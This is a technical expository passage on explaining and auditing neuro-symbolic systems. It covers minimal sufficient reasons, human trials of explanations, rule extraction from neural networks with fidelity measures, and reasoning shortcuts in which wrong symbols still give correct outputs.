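A valid trace can also contain conditions that made no difference. Suppose somebody writes the original stopping program as a decision tree, which checks first for a pedestrian and then, if there isn't one, for a red light. Turning each path of the tree into a rule gives:

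```
stop :- pedestrian.
stop :- not pedestrian, red_light.
```

This program always gives the same output as the original. But at a red light on an empty street, its trace lists the absence of a pedestrian as one of the reasons for stopping. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) uses the same pattern, a tree for "x₁ or x₂", to show that a path can include conditions that are unnecessary for an explanation.

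Their longer study, *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022), defines what an explanation does need. Let $\kappa$ be the function that the tree computes, $v$ an input and $c = \kappa(v)$ its output. A set $X$ of features is a sufficient reason for the output if fixing those features guarantees it, whatever values the others take:

$$\forall x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

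A set of inputs $X$ whose values guarantee the output is a minimal sufficient reason if no smaller set contained in $X$ also guarantees it. At the red light on the empty street, fixing `red_light` as true guarantees `stop` with or without a pedestrian. Fixing `pedestrian` as false does not guarantee `stop`, because the car goes if the light isn't red. The only minimal sufficient reason is therefore {`red_light`}. If a pedestrian is also present, {`pedestrian`} and {`red_light`} are both minimal sufficient reasons, matching the two traces from the previous example.

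Choosing a better tree doesn't always remove unnecessary conditions from a path. If $m$ conditions are joined by "or", a tree has to test them one at a time and can stop at the first true one. The path where only the last condition is true therefore contains all $m$ conditions, although the last one alone guarantees the output.

Izza and colleagues examined published decision trees from algorithms designed to produce small, readable ones, and found that between 55 and 75 per cent of the paths contained unneeded conditions. In a tree for noughts and crosses, one path tested five squares, but an X in each of two corners alone guaranteed the result. The researchers point out that in medicine, extra conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

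Removing redundant conditions takes little computation. The algorithm drops one condition at a time and checks whether the remaining ones still rule out every path to a different output. If they don't, it puts the condition back. The running time is at most proportional to the size of the tree times the number of features. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is much harder, but a reason with no redundant conditions should be enough for most readers.

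The justification tree for `go` has an unneeded condition too. Under the ambulance rule it lists both `ambulance` and `waved_on`, but the rule fails whenever an officer is waving the car on, whether or not there is an ambulance. s(CASP) is designed to include such conditions because they prevent it from searching the same case twice.

A minimal sufficient reason gives the conditions that guaranteed the result, while the full path gives the steps that led to it. The decision tree did check for a pedestrian before it checked the light, so the full path describes the process faithfully. An engineer looking for a fault needs that path, but a passenger who wants to know when the car will stop again needs the shorter reason.

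### Traces that are too long to check

Traces grow quickly with the depth of the reasoning. If every statement depends on three others, a tree five steps deep ends in 243 facts. Negated statements make the trace larger still, since each one needs a branch for every rule that could have made it false.

s(CASP) has several ways to keep a tree readable. It doesn't repeat the proof of a statement that it has already proved, it can translate the tree into English, and it lets the programmer choose which statements to print. That last option needs care. The heart-failure program recommends a type of drug, ACE inhibitors, partly because there is no evidence that the patient is pregnant or has a history of angioedema, a dangerous swelling. Leaving out negated conditions would shorten the trace, but it would also remove the lines that a doctor most needs to check.

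Eiter and colleagues describe research on two other ways to simplify explanations: grouping similar details and omitting irrelevant ones. Grouping helped people understand the explanation, while omitting details made it less effort to read.

### Whether people learn from these explanations

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a standard for machine learning that he called ultra-strong. To meet it, a system must teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the same examples alone. Researchers have since tested logic programs against this standard, and in the first successful trial, published in 2018, people classified new examples more accurately after reading a learned program.

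Later work showed that such explanations can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a game with the same structure as noughts and crosses but a different board, so that few would recognize it. Participants chose moves in 15 positions before training on further examples and in 15 more afterward. During training, one group saw only the correct answers, and the other also received text and pictures based on rules that a program had learned. The researchers measured the explanations' benefit as the difference in accuracy between learning with and without them.

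The researchers expected explanations to help only within limits on the complexity of the rules a person had to learn and on the work of applying them. They estimated this work by counting the symbols in every statement a person would have to work through. For a single move on a nine-square board, the count is 34. If applying the rules takes as much work as solving the problem directly, the explanation should bring no benefit. The results supported this view. Compared with people who learned alone, those given explanations within the limits did significantly better, and those given explanations outside them did significantly worse.

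For these trials, experts had to write templates to turn the learned rules into readable text. *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could produce the text instead. Its system learned a logic program for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. Two language models trained on code described the program in English, and a reasoning model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, combined the descriptions into an explanation. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a third model, o3-mini, then scored the explanations, so two of the three scoring models were partly rating their own output. The researchers checked the best explanations for errors before showing them to people.

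The researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took too long. Of the remaining 144, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also received explanations from the language models, and 42 received short explanations by experts. Each person then answered 15 questions about circuits, water pipes and searching an ordered list. The task was to choose the first test that would best narrow down the possible answers. The score depended on how evenly the test divided them:

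$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of possibilities in the smaller group. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them evenly scores 1, while a test that separates one from the other seven scores about 0.54. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the best available test always scored 1.

The type of explanation had no significant effect on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). With groups of this size, the trial could have missed a small benefit, but it does not support the claim that the language models' explanations helped.

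The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on their first question. In this group, those with expert explanations did better on circuits than those who learned alone (p = 0.046) and those with explanations from language models (p = 0.038). Both differences were large, at about one standard deviation. This evidence is weak because the researchers had not planned the comparison and used a single question to select the group. People who received explanations also saw highlighted feedback during training, so the text may not account for the whole advantage over learning alone.

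The language models' scores were a poor guide to whether an explanation would help people. The models rated the new explanations above the experts' templates from the earlier trials, although those templates had helped people and the new explanations did not. The researchers suspect that the models gave higher scores to thorough explanations that contained too much for people to take in. Both reasoning models date from early 2025. Newer ones might write better explanations, but a developer would need to test those on people too.

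All of these trials measured how well people performed a task after reading an explanation. Someone reviewing a car's traces must instead notice when a reason is wrong or missing. To test that skill directly, researchers could put errors, such as a missed pedestrian, into some traces and count how many the reviewers find.

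## Measuring an extracted program against its network

An extracted program can have short rules and valid traces and still differ from the network it describes. Before relying on its traces, an engineer needs to know what the extraction lost. Extraction loses information when it turns the network's continuous values into true or false, and when it leaves out parts of the network.

Researchers have worked on rule extraction since the late 1980s. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik presented in 1995, uses only a network's inputs and outputs, and grows a decision tree to reproduce those outputs. ERIC, which Joe Townsend and colleagues presented in 2021, converts the signals of an image classifier's internal pattern detectors to true or false and learns rules over those values. NeSyFOLD takes the same approach as ERIC but produces a logic program.

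### How NeSyFOLD builds a program

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) works on convolutional neural networks, image classifiers that slide small pattern detectors, called filters, across the image. It passes every training image through a trained network. For each image $i$ and each filter $k$ in the last convolutional layer, it reduces the filter's responses across the image to one number, $a_{i,k}$, which measures how strongly the filter responded.

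The next step turns each number into 0 or 1. The threshold for a filter depends on its mean response $\bar{a}_k$ over the training images and on the standard deviation $s_k$:

$$\theta_k = 0.6\,\bar{a}_k + 0.7\,s_k$$

Suppose a filter has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, so its threshold is 9.5. Responses of 9.6 and 40 both become 1, while 9.4 becomes 0. In the network's final layers, 9.4 and 9.6 would have had almost the same effect, and 40 a very different one.

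The result is a table with a row for each image and a column for each filter. A rule-learning algorithm called FOLD-SE-M uses it to find default rules with exceptions, such as:

```
bathroom :- f54, not f3, not ab1.
ab1 :- f12.
```

One rule classifies an image as a bathroom if filter 54 is on and filter 3 is off, unless the exception `ab1` applies. To learn such a rule, the algorithm adds conditions that cover many bathrooms and few other rooms. Suppose the conditions on filters 54 and 3 cover 900 bathrooms but also 60 bedrooms. The algorithm then looks for conditions that cover many of those bedrooms and few of those bathrooms. If filter 12 is on in most of the bedrooms and hardly any of the bathrooms, that condition becomes `ab1`. The algorithm can repeat this to find exceptions to the exception.

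To classify a new image, NeSyFOLD runs it through the convolutional layers, applies the same thresholds and tries the rules in order until one succeeds. The rules replace all the later layers, and s(CASP) can print the trace. A separate labelling step gives the filters names such as `bathtub`.

### What the thresholds cost

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta tested the method on photographs of rooms and roads and on 43 kinds of German traffic sign. They also tried it with Elite BackProp, a training method that makes only a few filters respond strongly to each class. In the table, the figure before each slash is for ordinary training and the figure after is for Elite BackProp. All figures except the number of conditions are percentages.

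| Images | Network's accuracy | Program's accuracy | Fidelity | Conditions in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97 | 92 / 92 | 93 / 93 | 28 / 12 |
| 3 rooms | 94 | 84 / 86 | 85 / 87 | 49 / 16 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96 | 92 / 91 | 94 / 92 | 26 / 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89 | 79 / 78 | 83 / 82 | 60 / 23 |
| 5 rooms | 85 | 64 / 67 | 67 / 70 | 131 / 30 |
| 10 rooms | 70 | 42 / 44 | 46 / 49 | 131 / 65 |
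| 43 traffic signs | 98 | 75 / 85 | 75 / 85 | 418 / 99 |

ERIC's programs were less accurate on every dataset, averaging 72 per cent, and had 211 conditions. ERIC's code is proprietary, so the comparison relies on its developers' published results.

The loss tends to grow with the number of classes, because the program then needs more filters and each threshold discards information. For the ten room classes, the researchers learned the rules from only the 10 per cent of images in each class on which the network was most confident. According to Sawant and Krejčí, Elite BackProp often shortens the rules by more than 60 per cent without reducing accuracy or fidelity. The averages here are consistent with that, although accuracy and fidelity both fell slightly on the two sets of road photographs.

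### Reading a fidelity score

Suppose a network is right on 900 of 1,000 test images, and a program extracted from it agrees with it on 950. A fidelity of 95 per cent sounds reassuring. But an auditor mostly wants explanations of the network's 100 errors, and all 50 disagreements may fall among them. Half of the errors would then be missing from the program. If there are only two possible outputs, the possibilities include these:

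| Where the 50 disagreements fall | Program's accuracy | Share of the network's errors that the program reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| All among the network's errors | 95% | 50% |
| 5 among its errors, 45 among its correct answers | 86% | 95% |
| All among its correct answers | 85% | 100% |

If there are only two possible outputs, a program that disagrees with the network where the network is wrong must be right. A program that reproduces only half of the network's errors but otherwise agrees with it therefore looks better than the network, with 95 per cent accuracy against 90.

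In this two-output case, an auditor can work out the split from published totals. Let $A_f$ be the network's accuracy, $A_P$ the program's accuracy and $d$ the share of images on which they disagree. The share on which the network is wrong and the program right is

$$\frac{d + A_P - A_f}{2}$$

For NeSyFOLD's two rooms, the share of images that the program classified correctly and the network did not is (0.07 + 0.92 − 0.97) / 2 = 0.01. The network was wrong on 3 per cent of the images, so the program reproduced about two-thirds of its errors. This estimate is rough because the published figures are whole percentages, and a difference of half a point could change it noticeably.

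The calculation fails with more than two outputs, since the program and the network can then be wrong in different ways. A developer can instead report fidelity on the set $E$ of test inputs that the network got wrong:

$$\text{fidelity on errors} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{i \in E} \mathbf{1}[P(x_i) = f(x_i)]$$

Measuring agreement on errors needs a large test set. Agreement of 95 per cent on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, but agreement of 50 per cent on 100 errors has a margin of about 10 points.

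A high score can also come from a program that has learned nothing. If the car's network outputs `go` on 950 of 1,000 images, the one-line program `go.` has a fidelity of 95 per cent and never stops. An engineer should therefore compare the fidelity $F$ with the share $F_0$ of images that receive the network's most common output:

$$\frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

The result is 0 for a program that matches the network no more often than a constant answer would, and 1 for a program that always matches it. NeSyFOLD's test sets contain equal numbers of each kind of room, so if the network's outputs are also roughly balanced, the sparse program scores about 0.86 with two kinds of room and 0.43 with ten.

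Fidelity also depends on which inputs are in the test set. If a program agrees with the car's network on 98 per cent of daytime images and 60 per cent of night-time images, and a tenth of the test images are from the night, the overall fidelity is 94.2 per cent. Eshbaugh measured such an effect on house prices in California, using a network and a linear formula fitted to its predictions. Because the outputs were numbers, the measure of fidelity was the share of the variation in the network's predictions $f(x)$ that the formula $g(x)$ accounted for:

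$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x) - g(x))^2]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(x))}$$

Training covered only the middle 80 per cent of homes by income. Fidelity was about 0.65 on held-out homes from that range, but 0.289 on the poorest tenth. It was also about 0.65 on the richest tenth, although the formula predicted prices better than the network there and worse than the network in the middle range. The fidelity score did not reflect this reversal because it is calculated by comparing the formula with the network, without using the actual prices.

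Eshbaugh argues that people tend to assume a formula faithful to a model also captures what makes the model accurate. Linear formulas are a crude kind of explanation, and a program with exceptions might capture this better, but a score that ignores the correct answers can't show that it does. Developers should also report the program's accuracy and its fidelity on each kind of input the system will receive.

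### Training a network to suit its rules

NeSyFOLD applies its thresholds after training, when the filters have already settled on values that suit the layers about to be replaced. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, blame this for the lost accuracy. They bring the thresholds into training, with a fixed number of filters assigned to each class. Let $s_{n,j}$ be filter $j$'s response to image $n$ after subtracting the threshold and squeezing the result into the range from 0 to 1. The target $t_{n,j}$ is 1 if the filter belongs to the image's class and 0 otherwise. For $N$ images and $F$ filters, the added penalty is

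$$L = -\frac{1}{NF} \sum_{n,j} \big[t_{n,j} \log s_{n,j} + (1 - t_{n,j}) \log(1 - s_{n,j})\big]$$

Training minimizes the ordinary classification loss plus five times this penalty. By the end, most values should be close to 0 or 1, so rounding them changes little. Choosing each class's filters at random worked slightly better than choosing the ones that already responded most strongly.

Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, extended the approach to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. These networks have no filters that each detect one local pattern. Their system, NeSyViT, replaces the final classification layer with 128 units whose values lie between 0 and 1. Training makes these values similar for images of the same class, pushes them toward 0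 or 1, and keeps most units off. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules from the rounded values.

| Images | Convolutional network: accuracy | Its program: accuracy / fidelity / conditions | Vision transformer: accuracy | NeSyViT program: accuracy / conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97 | 98 / 98 / 5 | 99 | 100 / 2 |
| 3 rooms | 94 | 95 / 95 / 7 | 98 | 99 / 3 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96 | 97 / 97 / 7 | 97 | 99 / 3 |
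| Desert road, driveway, highway | 88 | 89 / 89 / 18 | 91 | 98 / 5 |
| 5 rooms | 85 | 75 / 75 / 8 | 90 | 98 / 5 |
| 10 rooms | 69 | 61 / 63 / 29 | 76 | 94 / 14 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98 | 95 / 95 / 43 | 99 | 98 / 51 |

For convolutional networks, the new penalty raised the program's average accuracy from 78 to 87 per cent and its fidelity from 80 to 87 per cent, and cut the number of conditions by about half. In the task of telling two rooms apart, the program was slightly more accurate than its network. The formula for two outputs implies that the program corrected roughly half of the network's errors, so it would be a poor guide to those errors.

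Padalkar and Gupta do not report fidelity for NeSyViT. The ordinary transformer in the table is a separately trained network, so agreement with it would be little evidence of fidelity. The table also doesn't show that rules classify better than an ordinary final layer, because NeSyViT differs from the ordinary transformer in its training as well as its rules. Adding an ordinary classification layer to the same 128 units would separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the training.

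The short programs also need careful reading. One NeSyViT program for three rooms, with its labels shortened, is:

```
bedroom :- bed.
bathroom :- not kitchen_items.
kitchen :- refrigerator.
```

Taken alone, the second rule classifies any place without kitchen items as a bathroom. It works because the system tries the rules in order and reaches this one only if it has found no bed.

A program may be small only because learning failed. When Padalkar, Lee and colleagues left the thresholds out of their penalty, the program for classifying ten rooms shrank to a single condition and its accuracy fell to 8 per cent, below the 10 per cent it would have scored by always naming the same room.

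Another way to lose less is to avoid treating each filter as simply on or off. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, put a decision tree on top of the convolutional layers. Each branch tests a weighted sum of a few features. This can preserve differences in strength, but a reader then has to interpret a sum instead of a named condition.

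### Rules for the hidden layers

NeSyFOLD's rules begin at the last convolutional layer, so they don't explain anything before it. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) extracts rules for every hidden layer, working backwards from the output. It runs the training examples through the network and records the value of each node. A tree-learning algorithm, C5.0, finds conditions on the last hidden layer that predict the output. It then finds conditions on the layer below it that predict each of those conditions, and so on back to the input.

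Their worked example is a small network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has four nodes in the first hidden layer and two in the second. With simpler names, the extracted program is:

```
output_0 :- d_low.
output_1 :- not d_low.
d_low :- c_low.
d_low :- c_high.
c_low :- not a, not b.
c_high :- a, b.
```

Here `a` and `b` are the inputs, `c` is a node in the first hidden layer and `d` is a node in the second. Node `c` is low when both inputs are 0 and high when both are 1. In either case `d` is low and the output is 0.

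The program gives the right output for all four inputs and describes intermediate steps that an input-output rule would omit. But `d` receives signals from all four nodes in the first hidden layer, and the program mentions only one. C5.0 selected `c` because the recorded values of `c` predict those of `d`. It did not use the weights between them, so another node may have had more influence on `d`. An engineer could test the influence of `c` by giving it the value it has when both inputs are 1, keeping the other three nodes unchanged, and seeing whether `d` becomes low.

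A program of this kind allows a stricter measure than agreement on the final output. d'Avila Garcez and Odense write $N(x)$ for the state that a network reaches from state $x$. Let $i(x)$ be the set of true symbols that state $x$ stands for, and let $P$ derive the symbols for the next state. The stricter measure is the share of recorded states for which the program and the network lead to the same symbols:

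$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[P(i(x_j)) = i(N(x_j))\big]$$

Trieu and Son use "fidelity" more loosely, to compare the program's accuracy with the network's. In their main test, two of ten random features determined the class. The best program reached 94 per cent accuracy and its network 96.3 per cent, a ratio of 97.6 per cent. With two classes, however, a program and network with those accuracies could agree on anywhere from 90.3 to 97.7 per cent of inputs, depending on how far their errors overlap. On a harder task with three relevant features, the accuracies were 83.4 and 91.9 per cent, so agreement could be anywhere from 75.3 to 91.5 per cent.

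The programs did capture something useful, since they were more accurate than a decision tree learned directly from the data, which reached only 84.4 per cent on the first task and 52.3 per cent on the second. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, by contrast, the formula fitted to the network did worse than one fitted to the data. The rules also suggested that only a few hidden nodes mattered in the harder task. Trieu and Son trained a new network with 10 hidden nodes instead of 128, and its accuracy was just as high, at 92.1 per cent. This confirms that a small network is enough for the task, but not that the rules had identified the right nodes in the large one.

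### Reading a formula directly from the weights

Some networks can be translated into logic without approximation. d'Avila Garcez and Odense use the term "equivalence" when every network in a class can be written exactly as a set of logical statements, and every such set can be written exactly as a network in that class. They warn that a proof of equivalence doesn't necessarily provide a practical way to translate between networks and logic.

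Łukasiewicz neural networks are easy to translate into formulas because their weights are restricted. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) describes neurons that multiply each input by −1, 0 or 1, add a whole number called the bias, and limit the result to the range 0 to 1. Suppose a neuron receives `pedestrian` and `red_light`, with values $p$ and $r$ and weights of 1. With a bias of 0, it computes $\min(1, p + r)$, which is "or" in Łukasiewicz logic. With a bias of −1, it computes $\max(0, p + r - 1)$, which is "and". For inputs of 0 and 1, these are the ordinary "or" and "and". If every neuron has one of these forms, the formula is the network in another notation, so the two agree on every input.

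The hard part is getting training to end with whole-number weights. Leandro compared three training methods on six datasets, with ten runs each. The method best suited to exact formulas reached whole-number weights in every run on one dataset and in none on another. According to the paper, only one formula in all the experiments was exact without further approximation. It came from MONK-3, an artificial task about classifying robots, and is true when a robot has neither one particular body shape nor one particular jacket colour. It was right on 97.2 per cent of the 432 test cases, but the average over the ten runs was 71.4 per cent.

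The formula's remaining errors come from omitting part of the MONK-3 rule. Leandro attributes them to noise in the labels, but the designers of MONK-3 added noise only to the training examples. Under their rule, a robot belongs to the class if its body is not octagonal and its jacket is not blue, or if its jacket is green and it holds a sword. The formula includes only the first condition. The 12 robots, out of 432, that meet only the second condition account for the missing 2.8 per cent. Since the formula represents the network exactly, the network had also learned only the first condition.

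Another of the three methods gave the same answer for every input on five of the six datasets. On MONK-2, that constant answer scored 67.1 per cent, higher than one of the methods whose answers varied with the input. An exact formula for a network that ignores its input is faithful but useless, which is another reason to compare accuracy with that of a constant answer.

### When soft rules become hard

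Many rule-learning networks use soft weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each possible condition counts during training. Rounding these weights afterwards gives a readable rule but can change the answers. *Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) explains when this happens. Many such networks compute "and" by multiplication. If two conditions each have a value of 0.6, the result is 0.36, which counts as false. Rounding both values first makes them true, so the hard rule gives true.

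Their own system uses Gödel logic, in which "and" takes the smaller value and "or" the larger. The smaller of two values is above 0.5 exactly when both are, and the larger is above 0.5 exactly when at least one is. "Not" turns $x$ into $1 - x$, which is above 0.5 exactly when $x$ is below it. Rounding before or after the calculation therefore gives the same answer for every formula, as long as no value is exactly 0.5.

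Bizzaro and Daniele compared methods on 12 tabular datasets using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Rounding MLLP, a network that uses multiplication, lowered its average score from 0.87 to 0.84. Its score fell from 0.83 to 0.74 on a chess dataset but rose from 0.69 to 0.75 on a bank marketing dataset.

The loss was much larger in a game of noughts and crosses in which handwritten digits stood for the marks. The systems had to learn to recognize the digits and find the rule for winning, using only labels for whether X had won. Differentiable Logic Networks, which learn a logical operation for each node, scored 0.96 before rounding and 0.37 after, below the score of about 0.39 from always giving the most common answer. The best version of Bizzaro and Daniele's system produced formulas that scored 0.99.

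Gödel logic avoids the loss from rounding, but learning good rules is still difficult. Across the 12 tables, Bizzaro and Daniele's system averaged 0.85, below both the unrounded MLLP and an ordinary neural network at 0.89. On the two tasks with the most classes, it also scored lower than the rounded MLLP.

Later edits can change a program's accuracy again. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026) describes simplifying the rules of an event-prediction model, then putting the simplified rules back into the model and retraining only its output layer. Accuracy rose on some datasets and fell on others, so developers should measure the program that users will read, after all rounding and simplification.

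### Whether the outputs need to match

Even perfect agreement would not show that a program and a network reach their outputs in the same way. For example, the two-rule stopping program and its decision-tree version always give the same output but take different steps. For d'Avila Garcez and Odense, rule extraction is a search for rules that accurately describe the network's reasoning. Confirming that rules do this requires the swaps of internal activity discussed earlier.

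Low fidelity is not a fault in a NeSyFOLD or NeSyViT program unless someone uses it to explain the original network, because the program replaces the network's last layers and so doesn't need to match them. In one experiment, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues trained convolutional networks with only the penalty on the filters and no classification loss, so the networks' final layers never learned to classify. Those networks averaged 26 per cent accuracy, and the programs agreed with them on only 24 per cent of the images. Yet the programs averaged 79 per cent accuracy, slightly better than NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp.

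The reply holds only if the car runs the new system. It also doesn't cover another use that Padalkar, Wang and Gupta propose, in which experts read the rules to find biases in the original network and then correct its training data. For this use, the program has to describe the original network. The researchers support the proposal by citing the program's high fidelity, at least for a small number of classes. With ten classes of room, even their better program disagreed with the network on 51 per cent of the images. An expert reading those rules could find a bias that the network doesn't have, or miss one that it does.

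## Why correct answers do not show that symbols have their intended meaning

A program that makes the decision itself has no separate network to match, so fidelity is not an issue. But its facts still come from a concept extractor. Labelling every symbol in every image is expensive, and training only on correct outputs can produce a reasoning shortcut, like the network that reports pedestrians as red lights. The system's accuracy can still be almost perfect, and *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) describes such shortcuts as invisible in the outputs.

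### What the outputs leave open

Suppose a training image shows a pedestrian and no traffic light, and its label is `stop`. Three of the four possible pairs of symbol values fit this label. DeepProbLog's training only pushes their total probability towards 1, however it is divided among them. An image with the label `go` is more informative because only one pair fits it, the one in which both symbols are false.

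Most tasks have this ambiguity because they have more combinations of symbols than outputs. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives an example from adding two handwritten digits, where the label 10 fits nine pairs, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. The problem gets worse when the labels contain less information. Marra and colleagues describe a version with three images and no known total, where the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network can always meet this requirement by outputting 0 for every image.

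*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can also satisfy a one-way condition, "if P, then Q", by never outputting P. For example, if the only constraint in training were that the car must stop when there is a pedestrian, a network that never detected a pedestrian would satisfy it.

### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, found a way to count the shortcuts in a task without looking at any images. Let $g$ be the true values of the symbols in a scene. A map $\alpha$ gives, for each $g$, the values that the network outputs instead. A correct network has the identity map, $\alpha(g) = g$. Let $\beta(g)$ be the output that the rules derive from $g$, and let $S$ be the set of combinations that occur in training. A map fits the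 training data if it leaves every output unchanged. In the later version by Marconato and colleagues, the number of shortcuts is the number of fitting maps, minus one for the identity:

$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \in S\big] - 1$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of maps that the network can learn. The theorem assumes that each image determines the true symbols, that the symbols determine a single output, and that the rules are correct. It counts only deterministic shortcuts, in which the network gives the same definite answer for all images with the same true symbols.

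The driving program has four kinds of scene. The last column shows the shortcut in which the network treats pedestrians as red lights.

| Scene | True values (`pedestrian`, `red_light`) | Number of pairs with the same output | Values under one shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | (false, false) | 1 | (false, false) |
| Red light only | (false, true) | 3 | (false, true) |
| Pedestrian only | (true, false) | 3 | (false, true) |
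| Both | (true, true) | 3 | (false, true) |

A fitting map can send each scene to any pair with the same output, so there are 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fitting maps. One is the identity and the other 26 are shortcuts. Collecting more images doesn't reduce the number of shortcuts, because all four kinds of scene already occur in training.

In general, if $M$ combinations lead to the same output, that output multiplies the number of maps that fit by $M^M$. Adding the rule `stop :- stop_sign.` makes seven of eight combinations lead to `stop`, so 7⁷ = 823,543 maps fit. The rule improves the program's domain fit, but it also gives the network another symbol to confuse with the first two. Marconato and colleagues warn that if developers further train a network with a faulty `red_light` on such a rule, it may learn to treat stop signs as red lights too.

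These counts assume a single network that sees the whole image and can base either symbol on anything in it. Now suppose that each symbol has its own detector, which sees only its own evidence: the pedestrian detector responds only to whether there is a pedestrian, and the light detector only to whether there is a red light. If all four scenes occur in training, no shortcut remains:

- On an empty road the car must go, so both detectors must output false when their object is absent.
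- At a red light without a pedestrian the car must stop. The pedestrian detector outputs false, so the light detector has to output true.
- For a pedestrian without a red light, the same argument shows that the pedestrian detector has to output true.

The last step needs a scene with a pedestrian and no red light. If the developers collected all their images of pedestrians at crossings where the light was red, the light detector alone can produce every correct `stop`. A shortcut in which the pedestrian detector never fires is then possible again. A car that uses this shortcut passes every test at such crossings but doesn't stop when somebody steps into a road without traffic lights.

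Separate detectors also don't help with a symbol that the rules ignore. Neither stopping rule depends on `green_light`, so its detector could output the opposite of the truth, or always the same value, without changing any decision.

The rules, the training scenes and the maps that the network can learn are causes of shortcuts that appear directly in the formula. The training objective is a fourth cause because it defines what counts as a fit. DeepProbLog, abductive learning and the semantic loss all favour the same outputs once the symbols have definite values. They therefore share the same deterministic shortcuts, and replacing one method with another doesn't remove them.

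### Parity and digit sums

Separate detectors and complete data do not always ensure that symbols have their intended meaning. Consider a program that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. The pairs 00 and 11 give false, and 01 and 10 give true. A single network that reads both bits can map each pair to either pair with the same output, so 2² × 2² = 16 maps fit the data, and 15 of them are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues find that one shortcut remains when each bit has its own detector. In this shortcut, both detectors output 1 for 0 and 0 for 1. Flipping both bits does not change whether they differ, so the program's output is always correct even though both symbols are wrong.

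Addition is less ambiguous, but only with enough examples. Marconato and colleagues describe a training set of just two sums, in which images of 4 and 5 have the label 9 and images of 3 and 2 have the label 5. A single detector classifies all the images and could output 3 for the 4, 6 for the 5, 1 for the 3 and 4 for the 2, and both sums would still be correct. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 assignments fit the labels, and 59 of them are wrong.

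If training includes every pair of digits, the shared detector must give each digit its correct value. Two images of the same digit $d$ have the label $2d$, and the detector has to give both the same value, so that value must be $d$. XOR does not constrain the detector this way, because 00 and 11 have the same output. Without a shared detector, even the complete addition task has more than 10⁷⁸ shortcuts by the $M^M$ rule, because a network that processes both images together can replace any pair with another that has the same sum.

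### When correct outputs do guarantee correct symbols

A network can give a symbol a probability between 0 and 1. For a pedestrian on a road without traffic lights, it could give `pedestrian` a probability of 1 and `red_light` a probability of 0.5. The probability of `stop` is still 1, so training doesn't correct the 0.5. The counting theorem doesn't include mixtures like this one, and a task with just one deterministic shortcut can have infinitely many of them.

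Marconato and colleagues give a condition that rules out both kinds of shortcut. If there are no deterministic shortcuts and the inference layer satisfies a property called *extremality*, every network that fits the outputs as well as possible has the correct symbols. Extremality requires that, when two assignments give different outputs, any mixture of them makes its most probable output less probable than the most probable output under at least one of the assignments alone. In the driving program, an even mixture of "no symbols true" and "red light only" gives `stop` and `go` a probability of 0.5 each, while either assignment alone gives its output a probability of 1. A network therefore can't reach a perfect score by splitting probability between the two assignments. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss both have this property.

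The guarantee also relies on the assumptions of the counting theorem, unlimited data and training that reaches the best possible score. Real networks only come close, and small errors in the outputs can hide larger errors in the symbols. For tasks like complete digit addition, where one detector classifies $k$ separate images, Marconato and colleagues report a bound on the symbol error in terms of the output error:

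$$\text{symbol error} \le \text{constant} \times (\text{output error})^{1/k}$$

With two images, an output error of 1 per cent is compatible with a symbol error on the order of 10 per cent, partly because wrong digits can cancel out in a sum.

When shortcuts are possible, no such bound exists. Suppose an image shows both a pedestrian and a red light, and the network gives `red_light` a probability of 1 and `pedestrian` a probability of $\varepsilon$. The probability of `stop` is 1 for any $\varepsilon$, so the loss on the output is $-\ln 1 = 0$. The loss on the true pair of symbols is $-\ln \varepsilon$, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. It is about 4.6 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and about 13.8 when $\varepsilon$ is one in a million.

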